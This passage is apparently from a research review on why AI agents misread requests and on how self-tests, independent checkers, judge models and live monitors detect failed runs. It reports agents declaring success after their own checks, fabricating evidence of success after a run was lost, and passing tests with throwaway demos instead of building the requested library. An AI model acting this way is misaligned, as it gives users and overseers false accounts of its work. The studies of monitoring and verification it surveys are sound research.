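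Compaction is not always harmful. In one case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction, an agent had found a list of prize winners and run two searches that failed. Every summary kept the list and noted that one clue was still unsolved. Agents that continued from the summaries finished in 2 to 5 actions, compared with 11 in the original run. The paper attributes this to the case being simple, with every fact settled.

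An agent may be more likely to check the original if the harness deletes old material instead of paraphrasing it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compared ways of shortening a coding agent's record. When the harness deleted old tool output and left a visible gap, the agent reread files about four to five more times per task. When the harness replaced the output with a summary, the agent took only 1.3 extra steps of any kind. The paper suggests that a plausible paraphrase discourages the agent from returning to the source. The experiment involved files, not user requests, but the result is a good reason to keep the user's request in its original wording.

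*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI restores the initial context when it compacts, and that Google's Gemini CLI is the only agent examined that checks its own summaries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the evidence for tuning compaction rests on one strong study, which included no coding agents.

### Tested and recommended practices

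People who work with agents often recommend rereading the request word for word, keeping it in a file, or starting again from a written specification. Most of the tests closest to these practices were done on conversations rather than long agent runs.

| Practice | Closest test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the request near the end | Recap recovered about half the loss | Conversations only, with two older models |
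| Repeat the request at every turn | Snowball recovered 18% of the loss with GPT-4o and 31% with GPT-4o-mini | Same as above |
| Start again from one complete instruction | Models given all the shards in a list scored about 95% as high as with the original | Someone has to write the complete instruction |
| Drop the model's earlier output | In real chats, one-sentence summaries often did better than full replies | The chats had no files or tool results to lose |
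| Keep the request in a file | None; Huang, Choshen and colleagues mention such files without testing them | Whether agents reread the file and follow it |
| Mark unconfirmed claims in summaries | None; *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* recommends it | Whether later sessions take notice of the marks |

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and taking the result to a new conversation. They inferred this advice from their results but did not test it. The bulleted list in their control came from the researchers, whereas a model that has misunderstood the request might write its misunderstanding into the consolidated version. The mediator experiment is a closer test of the advice because a model did the rewriting, and the model's version recovered much less of the loss than the list did.

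A specification that the agent writes has the same weakness. The developer of the "full pipeline" project blamed the agent's specification for part of the misunderstanding, and restarting from it would have kept the error. A safer file would contain the employee's exact sentence and list the agent's assumptions separately, for example "assumed January to March". The agent in a new session would then see that the period was a guess, and so would the employee if she opened the file.

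## The view that only an independent check can catch a misreading

An agent that rereads the employee's exact sentence will probably interpret it the same way again. Supporters of independent checks therefore want the test or review to come from a person or system that did not start from the agent's interpretation.

### The shared-reading argument

The case against relying on self-checks has five steps:

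1. The agent forms a reading of the request.
2. It does the work according to that reading.
3. It uses the same reading to decide what results its test should expect.
4. The test fails only if the work differs from those expected results.
5. So work that follows the reading faithfully passes the test, whether the reading is right or wrong.

The conclusion is that a passed self-check is very weak evidence about the reading. In terms of odds:

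odds of a right reading after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the reading is right) / P(pass if the reading is wrong)

If a careful agent passes its own test 95% of the time whether its reading of the task is right or wrong, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the reading is right. The test can still find slips, because a slip makes the work differ from the agent's reading.

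*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives a formal version of this view for software. A coding agent interprets a specification, writes a program and tests from that interpretation, and keeps working until the program passes the tests. If the interpretation is wrong, the program can pass the tests even though neither matches the specification.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case of this in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform. In a task about a material that hardens under load, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters. It used the same interpretation in its code and in the expected results in its tests. The tests passed, but the code failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

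### When the expected result comes from elsewhere

The argument fails at step 3 if the expected result comes from another source. Suppose the employee had told the agent that the finance department's total for the quarter was £4.2 million. The agent would have compared its January to March total with that figure, and the two would probably not have matched. The agent could also have found outside evidence itself by opening the fiscal calendar or last quarter's report. So the view is too strong if it means that another party must run the check, because what matters is where the expected result comes from.

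However, a test supplied by the user protects only what it covers. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents for a software library. When the agents could use the tests, they passed them by putting the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demo, and either left the library unused or didn't write it.

Step 3 also weakens if the agent forgets its own work before writing the test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to short programming tasks. They kept only the wrong solutions that weren't too easy to expose, then asked the model that had written each one to write tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the wrong solution and passed on a correct one.

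Tests the model wrote in the same conversation as the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. Showing the model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it only the code. Asking it to reason step by step or verify its tests didn't remove the disadvantage.

The researchers also counted how often a test made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, whatever result the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often did this less than the others but detected more faults. So the other tests reached the faulty behaviour, but more of them expected the wrong answer, as step 3 predicts. The faults were in short programs, and many were probably not misreadings. Even the tests written in the fresh conversation missed three quarters of the faults.

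### Turing's analysis of failed terminal tasks

The most widely applicable figures on confident failure come from Turing, a company that builds training and evaluation data for AI models. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Park (2026) analysed the 45 hardest tasks in Turing's set for the benchmark of the same name, which tests agents working in a computer terminal. Ten configurations, each a model with a particular harness and settings, attempted every task eight times, for 3,600 trials. After excluding failures caused by faults in the harness or the grading, Park had 2,980 left to classify.

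She attributed 38.4% of these failures to misreading the problem. In 65.4% of all failures, the agent ran its own checks, took them as passing and declared success. Only 1.8% of the failures produced no usable result, so in nearly every case the user would have received something that looked finished.

In one task based on a clinical trial, the agent had to flag "treatment-emergent" events, which broadly means health problems that began or got worse after treatment started. It applied the right rule to a different population from the one the trial protocol specified, so it wrote "Y" where the correct flag was "N". It then checked the output against its own understanding of the rules and reported success. The mistake closely resembles the one in the revenue run.

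In 528 of the 1,143 failures labelled as misreadings, the agent did a correct computation on the wrong set. In another 395, it confused two sets of identifiers, which looks more like a false belief about the data than a misreading of the request. In the other 220, it turned a rule written in prose into the wrong formula.

The share of misreadings depends heavily on which tasks Turing chose:

| Type of failure | Tasks | Share of the 45 tasks | Share of failures | Claimed success after a passing check |
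|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 18 | 40.0% | 38.4% | 65% |
| Left out part of a stated requirement | 13 | 28.9% | 28.8% | 60% |
| Missed a numeric threshold | 10 | 22.2% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Broke when operations repeated or overlapped | 4 | 8.9% | 9.0% | 67% |
| Failed to deliver a usable result | 17 | 37.8% | 1.8% | 0% |

The first four task counts add up to 45, and each type accounts for almost the same share of failures as of tasks. Park assigned the type by comparing the grader's verdict with the failure that reviewers had expected the task to provoke. The 38.4% therefore seems to reflect how many tasks in the set were expected to provoke a misreading, and does not estimate how often agents misread ordinary requests. Misreadings also make up 38.4% only of the failures. They make up about 32% of all 3,600 trials, on tasks chosen for their difficulty.

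Park reports that the types of failure stayed stable across the ten configurations, even though capability varied 4.7-fold. This could mean that misreading persists as models improve. But if the task mostly determines the type of failure, a weak agent and a strong agent that fail the same task will get the same label, so some of the stability comes from the method. Park also found that how often an agent recognised its failure had little relationship to its capability. This finding is more informative because she labelled recognition separately.

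She also compared what agents did in successful and unsuccessful trials:

| The agent's behaviour | Passing trials | Failing trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a validation command | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Asserted success | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Hedged or mentioned a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% |

A user who knows only that the agent ran a check has learned almost nothing about whether the work is right. The checks may still have been useful, since agents could have used them to find and fix errors before finishing. The comparison also covers only whether an agent ran a check, not whether the check passed.

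Repeating a check doesn't help if every repetition makes the same assumption. In one task, the agent ran its program 100 times and got identical output each time. The grader failed the program because its output changed when it divided the work differently, which the agent had never tried.

Turing sells training data, and the article ends by inviting readers to request samples, so the company benefits from showing failures that better data might fix. Park suggests remedies, including breaking the request into requirements independently and searching for counterexamples, but did not test them.

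### Thin tests and shared misreadings

Academic studies also find that an agent passing its own tests is weak evidence that its work is correct. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build software features in stages, and ran hidden tests after each stage. Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. In the odds formula, with "right reading" replaced by "correct stage", a passing self-test multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

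A failing self-test often had little effect on the agent either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent blamed the failure on an unrelated or older problem. It checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

These numbers alone don't show that the agents misread anything, because a self-test can also pass if it never tries the case that would fail. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) supports that explanation. It had agents write tests from detailed specifications, then measured how many deliberately broken versions of a program the tests caught. The best agent's tests caught only 55%, though on average 88% of the tests agents wrote were valid, meaning that a correct program passed them. The agents had mostly understood the specification but written too few tests.

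Sion and April also found incomplete tests rather than misreadings shared by the program and its tests. Their builder agent wrote a correct program in all 15 runs of the main experiment, but its tests left some of the program's behaviour unchecked. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most failed programs passed the agent's own tests but failed the withheld ones, which could be explained by either incomplete tests or a shared misreading.

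Wang and colleagues came closer to separating them. They found 239 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated criterion and passed, and no error had carried over from the previous stage, but the code still failed the hidden tests. In 54.4% of these, the cause was wrong logic or a misread specification, which the study counts together. In another 24.3%, the code missed a case or implemented only part of the requirement.

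They then examined 60 such stages to find out whether the agent could have known what the hidden test expected. In 34, a specification stated it, in 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the existing code. A second reader with the same documents could in principle have caught the first 46. The last 14 are more like the revenue run, where the answer was in a table the agent never opened.

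An agent can fix thin tests by writing more of them, but if it has misread the task, more tests based on the same misreading will also pass. Asking for more testing doesn't seem to help much in either case. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared prompts that led agents to start or stop writing tests, and found no statistically significant difference in how many software problems any of the four models solved.

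### How independent a check has to be

The easiest way to get an independent check is to start a fresh conversation with the same model. In Sion and April's experiment, a builder based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from written specifications, and the researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of those services. The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults. A second copy of the model, which wrote tests from the specification before seeing any code and added more after reading it, detected 95.4%.

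Replacing the second copy with GPT-5.5, from another company, brought the figure back to 85.1%. The researchers compared only one pair of models, so they can't tell whether the cause was the different provider or different ability at this task. The fresh copy and the builder also performed the same on 34 of the 46 faults, so the fresh copy's advantage came from the other 12.

Their result on ambiguity is more relevant to misreadings. The researchers deliberately left five points open in one specification, such as whether a rule about ignoring letter case applied beyond the basic Latin alphabet. The copy that read the specification before seeing the code raised that question in 3 or 4 of 5 runs, depending on the setup. The builder never raised it, and neither did a copy that had the code from the start. Reading the request before the work seems to make an open question easier to notice, but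 five runs on one specification are not much evidence.

A separate checker can still make the same mistake as the agent it checks. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes tests without seeing the other's attempted repair, and the repairing agent can't change those tests. After training, the pair solved 72.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, 11.4 points more than the original system without tests. According to the paper, the two agents "can still share a mistaken interpretation of the issue". *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an experiment in which a separate tool wrote the tests. Among the repairs that passed those tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the withheld evaluation.

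In the revenue run, a fresh copy of the model wouldn't see the notes and column headings that mention January to March. But it would have the same default reading of "the last quarter", so it would probably choose the same months and approve the report. It might instead notice that the phrase is ambiguous, as the copy that read the specification first did, but it would still need outside information to resolve the ambiguity.

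In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), two Amazon researchers, tested the difference between another opinion and outside information. They gave ten models 2,180 finished pieces of code to review. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct version by the same model. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

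The researchers also gave agents chains of 20 software requests, each building on the result of the last. Agents that received no feedback completed 51% of the chains on average. In another condition, hidden tests checked the work on each request, and if it failed, the agent received one message saying so and one chance to repair it. Completion rose to 59%, although the gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model, and agents broke working features in more of the chains.

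The message was much shorter than a review, but it depended on tests that the agent had never seen. More specific information helped more. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as telling the agent three times that its work was wrong. Cuadron and Gupta argue that a named test gives the agent a fact, whereas a bare rejection leaves it with only its own belief about what it built.

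### Models that judge a whole run

A judge can also read the record of a run to look for the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on 1,423 of their labelled runs. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5. Each received the task and the full record, and had to name the step with the first mistake or answer that there was none.

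Among the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, finding the exact step of the mistake in 26.8% of flawed runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal tasks, with 32.3%. On biological data analysis, where the runs are much shorter, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. The judges came close more often than they found the exact step, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in about half of the long runs.

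Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but on software one judge flagged too many runs and another flagged too few. The table shows how many runs each flagged. Its last column is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Type of run | Found the exact step | Flagged runs with a mistake | Flagged runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 21.9% | 82% | 55% |
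| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 7.2% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal | 32.3% | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal | 24.6% | 92% | 51% |

On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught most of the flawed runs but raised a false alarm on more than half of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed two thirds of the flawed runs. On terminal tasks, both flagged too many runs.

The best overall detection scores were only about two points higher than a judge would get by flagging every run. The paper uses F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that were flawed) with recall (the share of flawed runs that were flagged). The best F1 on terminal runs was 88.2%, but because three quarters of those runs contained a mistake, flagging every run would have scored about 86%. On software runs, the best judge scored 69.9%, and flagging every run would have scored about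 68%.

These judges were also less independent than a tester who sees only the request. For most runs, they read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so they saw its interpretation along with the evidence. Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing faulty code is enough to make a model worse at testing it. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether hiding the agent's reasoning would improve the judges.

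### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own judge, called Scout, from an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 1,904 of the labelled software and terminal runs. The labels marked each step as right or wrong but didn't include reasons, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the runs with their labels and had it write an explanation for each verdict. They kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels.

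Scout first learned to reproduce these explanations. In a second stage, it wrote four analyses of each run, and the training favoured those that earned more reward than the group's average:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

In a run with mistakes, the step score is the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong. In a run without mistakes, the score is 1 if Scout marks every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

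Multiplying the two shares prevents Scout from earning easy reward by marking every step correct. Suppose a 30-step run has two wrong steps and Scout marks all 30 as correct. Averaging the shares would give it 0.5, while multiplying them gives it 0. If it finds one of the wrong steps and wrongly flags one of the 28 correct ones, the product is 27/28 × 1/2, or 0.48. Its verdict on the whole run is right, so the full reward is 0.64. The verdict term also gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any wrong steps.

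To test whether Scout was useful, the researchers took several finished attempts at each task and had Scout estimate how likely each one was to be correct. They kept the attempt with the highest estimate.

| Tasks solved | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | 67.4% | 76.8% |
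| Gemini 3 Flash chooses an attempt | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses an attempt | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses an attempt | 90.2% | 78.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which is about seven more of the 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices solved only about six more of the 500 tasks than the best single attempt. On biological data analysis, which Scout never saw in training, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

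Scout's training runs came from the same families of benchmarks as the two larger tests, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers excluded overlapping tasks. It claims that Scout finds first mistakes better than the larger judges but gives no figures for this. So there is better evidence that Scout can choose a good attempt than that it can locate an error.

### Choosing a finished run and stopping a bad one

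Choosing among finished attempts helps only if at least one of them is right. When the task is misread, often none is, because agents tend to misread the same phrase in the same way. In Turing's data, the 528 failures that computed the right thing over the wrong set came from eight tasks. With 80 attempts per task, 82.5% of the attempts at those tasks failed this way. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, five attempts would all fail 38% of the time. The true figure would be higher if nearly all attempts failed on some of the tasks.

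If all five attempts in the revenue run used January to March, Scout could only choose the best version of the wrong report. If one attempt used February to April, Scout would still need some basis for choosing it. The different dates could alert the user that the request was ambiguous, but Scout scores each attempt separately and doesn't compare how they interpreted the request.

The method also lets every bad attempt run to the end, so an agent that misread the request may already have emailed its report to the regional managers. To prevent that, a checker would have to recognise the misreading from an unfinished run, and the selection experiments did not test whether Scout can do so.

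## The dispute over how early a run is decided and who could tell

A checker can stop a bad run in time only if the run goes wrong at a recognisable point and someone could see the mistake there. The four views differ on both conditions. If most failed runs go wrong visibly in the first few steps, a question at the start or a live monitor (a model that reads the run as it happens) would prevent most of the damage. If runs go wrong late, or gradually become less likely to succeed, a question at step 1 comes too soon, and checking at intervals and keeping saved states makes more sense. The revenue run goes wrong at step 3 without any sign. The employee could have prevented the error by answering a question, but a monitor would have needed information from outside the run.

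### Three timestamps for each failure

The main evidence that runs go wrong early comes from *Failure as a Process*, in which Zhao and colleagues recorded when each of 1,184 failed runs went wrong. They ran seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, where a program grades each task by testing the final state of the computer. They kept 89 tasks so that they could compare all 21 combinations of model and harness on the same work, which left 1,794 complete runs, 610 of them successful.

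Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each failed run and cited its evidence. Two people then read the whole run independently and decided the final labels. Their agreement was at least 0.94 on timing and 0.83 on causes, where 1 is perfect. Because both people started from the same draft, some of that agreement may come from the model.

The annotators marked three points in each run:

| Point in the run | Meaning | Median step |
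|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, looking back, determined the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the annotators saw no recovery | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that showed something was wrong, in runs that had one | About 16 |
| End of the run | | 27 |

In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, about a quarter of the way through a typical run, and the first sign of it usually came around nine steps later.

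The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step. The median error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps varied so much that the difference between those medians is not the median gap. In 39% of the runs, lock-in came at the same step as the error. In 44% the agent had three or more steps to recover, and in 239 runs (20%) it had more than ten. A monitor that checked every fifth step would therefore be too late for many of these runs but in time for a substantial minority.

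### The website in the wrong directory

The run that built a website in the wrong directory shows how long an early error can stay hidden. At step 2 the agent, which ran on GPT-5, used a single command to search for the repository and move into it. The search evidently found nothing, in which case the command leaves the agent in its current folder without printing a message.

At step 6 the agent tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and started on the site. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step. The first error message came 17 steps later, at step 23, when the agent tried to record its work in version control.

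Printing the current folder at step 3 would probably have exposed the mistake. A monitor could have requested that check without knowing anything about what the user wanted, so this run is stronger evidence for checking the environment early than for asking the user questions early.

It is less clear that the run was beyond saving at step 6. An agent that understood the message at step 23 could presumably have found the repository and copied the finished pages into it. Lock-in measures only how these agents handled their mistakes. A different agent, or the same agent with a saved state to return to, might have recovered later.

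### Causes and recoveries

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to agents misusing available information. Within this group, false premises account for 30.7% of all decisive errors, the largest share, and specification neglect, in which the agent ignores or forgets an explicit task requirement, accounts for 14.9%. The rest of the group consists of misread output, ignored warnings and actions taken before basic checks. Missing knowledge or skill accounts for 32.8% of the decisive errors, and obstacles in the environment for 9.4%.

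In their example of a false premise, a Gemini agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location and set its access rules. It ran a command that first created the folder and then used sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, to add a group of users. The command returned an error because sudo was not installed. The shell runs the second half of such a command only if the first half succeeds, so the error implied that the folder already existed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create it. It then created another folder in the wrong place, its home directory, where it set the access rules and confirmed that they were correct.

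Rereading the request would have reminded this agent where the folder belonged, but the agent already knew it was using a different location. It needed to question its belief about permissions. Rereading addresses the cause of specification neglect more directly, because in those cases the agent has lost track of words in the request.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. These recoveries complicate the case for intervening at the first mistake. An observer at step 7 can see that the agent has made an error, but the error becomes "decisive" only if nobody corrects it later.

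Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on a signal than on whether one appears.

Part of that gap probably comes from how responses were counted. In a failed run, a response counted only if it came before lock-in, which happened by step 12 in half of the runs, while the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In many failed runs, the first sign may therefore have come too late for a response to count. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent had the whole run to respond. A fairer comparison would measure how often agents in each group acted on signals that arrived while recovery was still possible.

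After lock-in, an agent's own account of its run becomes unreliable, so someone who waits for it to report a problem may get a false report instead. In 28% of the failed runs, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 26%, it fabricated evidence of success at some point, and 84% of those fabrications began at or after lock-in.

### What a live monitor could see

Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor, with and without the task's requirements. It read 2,659 partial records cut from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. Without being told how each run ended, it judged whether the run had already passed lock-in.

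| Cause of the failure | Caught with the task's name only | Caught with the requirements too |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Specification neglect | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Missing capability | 12% | 30% |
| Environment | 38% | 42% |

When the monitor flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of the failures before lock-in, and its median warning time was zero steps.

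The best evidence here for going back to the user's words is that the monitor caught about one in five cases of specification neglect when it had the requirements, and almost none without them. However, the monitor without the requirements knew only the name of the task, whereas an agent normally has the full request in its context from the start. The experiment therefore shows that an outside reader needs the request, but not that an agent would catch its own mistakes by rereading it. The monitor also had no earlier commitment to any interpretation, so its results support independent checks at least as much as they support going back to the request.

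Another possibility is that monitors detect hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. Zhao and colleagues reject this because their monitor raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. This is some evidence against it but not conclusive, because successful runs come mostly from easier tasks, so a monitor that flagged only hard tasks would also not flag most successful runs.

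*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a better test, which compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. It also describes an existing system, FailFast–RestartSmart, whose developers trained it partly on such pairs. The system predicts failure from an unfinished run and restarts runs that look unpromising. This saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes), with false alarms on 5% of the good runs. So the early part of a run seems to give some useful signal of failure even after allowing for task difficulty, at least on software tasks.

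The agent's own confidence is a weaker signal. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty on deep-research tasks, in which agents search for and combine information. Each measure's score is the probability that it rates a random failed run as more uncertain than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent's stated confidence scored 0.85 at the end of the run, but no measure scored above 0.60 halfway through. The paper attributes the low midpoint scores to path switching. Agents often change their line of search, so uncertainty at that point may concern a line that the agent later drops.

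That result favours checking a run at the end over monitoring it partway through, and the paper recommends using final confidence to decide whether to start again. But in the revenue run, the agent would probably be confident at step 40 too, because every test it wrote had passed.

### Failures without one early turning point

Other studies dispute that a single early step decides most failures. Rahman and colleagues conflict with this most clearly, finding no first mistake in about 43% of their failed runs. Both collections take many of their terminal runs from the public *CodeTracer* data, so different agents are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

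The labelling rules probably explain more of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run, even if several weak decisions contributed. Rahman and colleagues let annotators answer that no step was wrong and did not let them use hindsight. A reasonable guess that ruined a run could therefore count as a decisive error for Zhao and colleagues but not as a mistake for Rahman and colleagues. Neither rule is wrong, but the claim that "most failures begin by step 7" holds only under a rule that assigns a decisive error to every failed run.

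The wording of the prompt can also change which step a model blames. In their prompt for finding the critical error in a run, Qi and colleagues tell the judging model that steps 1 to 3 are often normal exploration and that it should not mark them as critical unless they clearly introduce the root cause. This is sensible for most runs, but it makes a model less likely to blame step 3 of the revenue run.

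#### Reaching the right code and then losing it

Some agents also get a long way into a task before failing. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 runs on real software problems by seven models in three harnesses. They compared each run with the reference patch, which is the project developers' own fix. If a failed run changed at least half of the functions that the reference patch changes, they counted it as having reached the right place but written the wrong fix.

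The table shows how often this happened in SWE-Agent, one of the harnesses. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, while PolyBench Verified covers four programming languages.

| Share of failed runs that edited the right functions | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 12.4% |

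The stronger models usually failed after finding the right code on SWE-bench, but on PolyBench they more often failed to find or read it, which is closer to an early error. The evidence for the paper's main claim about capable models therefore comes mostly from the Python tasks.

Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 of the SWE-bench failures that had reached the right functions. The largest group, 39.7%, showed what they call coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code and then overwrites its own progress. Most of these agents edited the right file at least three times and kept none of the edits. In 97 runs, the agent wrote a patch close to the reference and later damaged it. In five of those runs, an intermediate patch was identical to the reference.

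The researchers ran the official tests on those five patches, and all five passed. This was nearly certain because the patches matched the known solution. It still shows that the five runs were not lost early, since each agent had a correct solution at some point. The result doesn't show how a checker could have known when to save the work. Kim and colleagues identified the patches by comparing them with the reference solution, which nobody has in real use, and a project's existing tests often don't cover the bug that the agent is fixing.

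Coherence collapse made up 21.7% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest. This seems to support checking long runs repeatedly, but repeated editing makes a run longer, so length may be a result of the collapse as well as a cause. Runs that damaged a nearly correct patch were about equally common at every length.

These failures could also come from an early misreading, since an agent can edit the right function and still misunderstand what the function should do. Kim and colleagues classify 33.0% of the 914 failures as semantic errors, where the location is right and the logic is wrong. They acknowledge that they distinguish this group from coherence collapse by how much of the new text matches the reference, so the labels don't explain why the agent went wrong.

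#### Naming a problem and carrying on

Sometimes the agent can tell that something is wrong. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, looked for runs in which an agent states a conflict in its reasoning and then acts without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, under the rule that nothing influences the variable U. Its analysis produced two links pointing into U. The agent wrote that this "contradicts the constraint", but later reversed the two links without investigating why the data conflicted with the rule, and although the result obeyed the rule, the run failed.

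They collected 44 runs by a Qwen model on command-line tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each complete run. Claude flagged this pattern in 16 runs, and 15 of those failed (94%). Of the 28 unflagged runs, 13 failed (46%). Claude's instructions included three examples from these runs, but excluding those three runs lowered the failure rate among flagged runs only to 92%.

But the evidence is thin. Counting words such as "however" and "contradicts" separated good runs from bad about as well as the judge did, with failure rates of 90% and 39%. On 43 runs by another model, Gemma4-31B, the flagged runs failed 75% of the time and the others 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning for the judge to read. No person checked whether the flagged passages fit the definition.

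The first flag came a median of 84% of the way through the failed Qwen runs, with nine steps left. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the signal could trigger a late intervention but not an early one. A late flag doesn't mean the run was decided late, because the conflict the agent names may result from something it did much earlier. This judge would have nothing to flag in the revenue run, because the agent never meets a conflict.

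### Testing the labels by restarting runs

All of these studies judge a run by reading its record, and most of the labels come from people or models who know that the run failed. Knowing this can make an ordinary step look fatal. Comparing runs of the same task can avoid this problem. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lines up successful and failed runs by web agents and finds the last state they share before they diverge. This method doesn't require anyone to judge which step was wrong, but it can't locate an error that every attempt makes, because it needs a successful run for comparison.

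A more direct method is to go back to a step in a failed run, let the agent try again from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They write V(t) for the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t with its remaining budget of steps:

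drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

A failed run's chance of success starts at the task's normal success rate and ends at zero, so the drops add up to the starting rate. Shen and colleagues call the failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of that total, and erosion otherwise.

Suppose agents choose the employee's February to April period in 40% of attempts at the revenue task, so V starts at 0.40. After the agent writes "January to March" in its notes, V might be 0.05 rather than 0, because an agent occasionally opens the fiscal calendar later. Step 3 then accounts for 0.35 of the 0.40 loss, or 88%, and the failure is a cliff, although nothing in the record looks wrong.

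Shen and colleagues measured 47 failed runs this way, restarting the agent an average of 331 times per run. They classified 17 as cliffs and 30 as erosion. The median position of the largest drop was 28% of the way through the run, close to the early timing Zhao and colleagues reported for different tasks and models. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit. A second, weaker Qwen model gave nearly the same results, with 20 cliffs, 40 erosions and a median of 27%.

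In one cliff, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in a plotting library. Restarted just after it read the relevant class at step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. At step 6 it decided that the problem must be in a different class and searched for it. Restarted from there, it succeeded in none of 32. The agent had settled on the wrong explanation, though the search itself did no harm. Three of the four main judging models marked the mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its full diagnosis, and the fourth marked it at step 49.

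These measurements partly support both sides. The largest drop in the chance of success often comes early, but in most failed runs no single step accounts for most of the loss. The median gap between the largest drop and the point of no return, after which the researchers were confident that the chance of success was below 15%, was six steps, and in a quarter of the runs it was at least 30. That leaves more room for repair than the one-step window Zhao and colleagues found.

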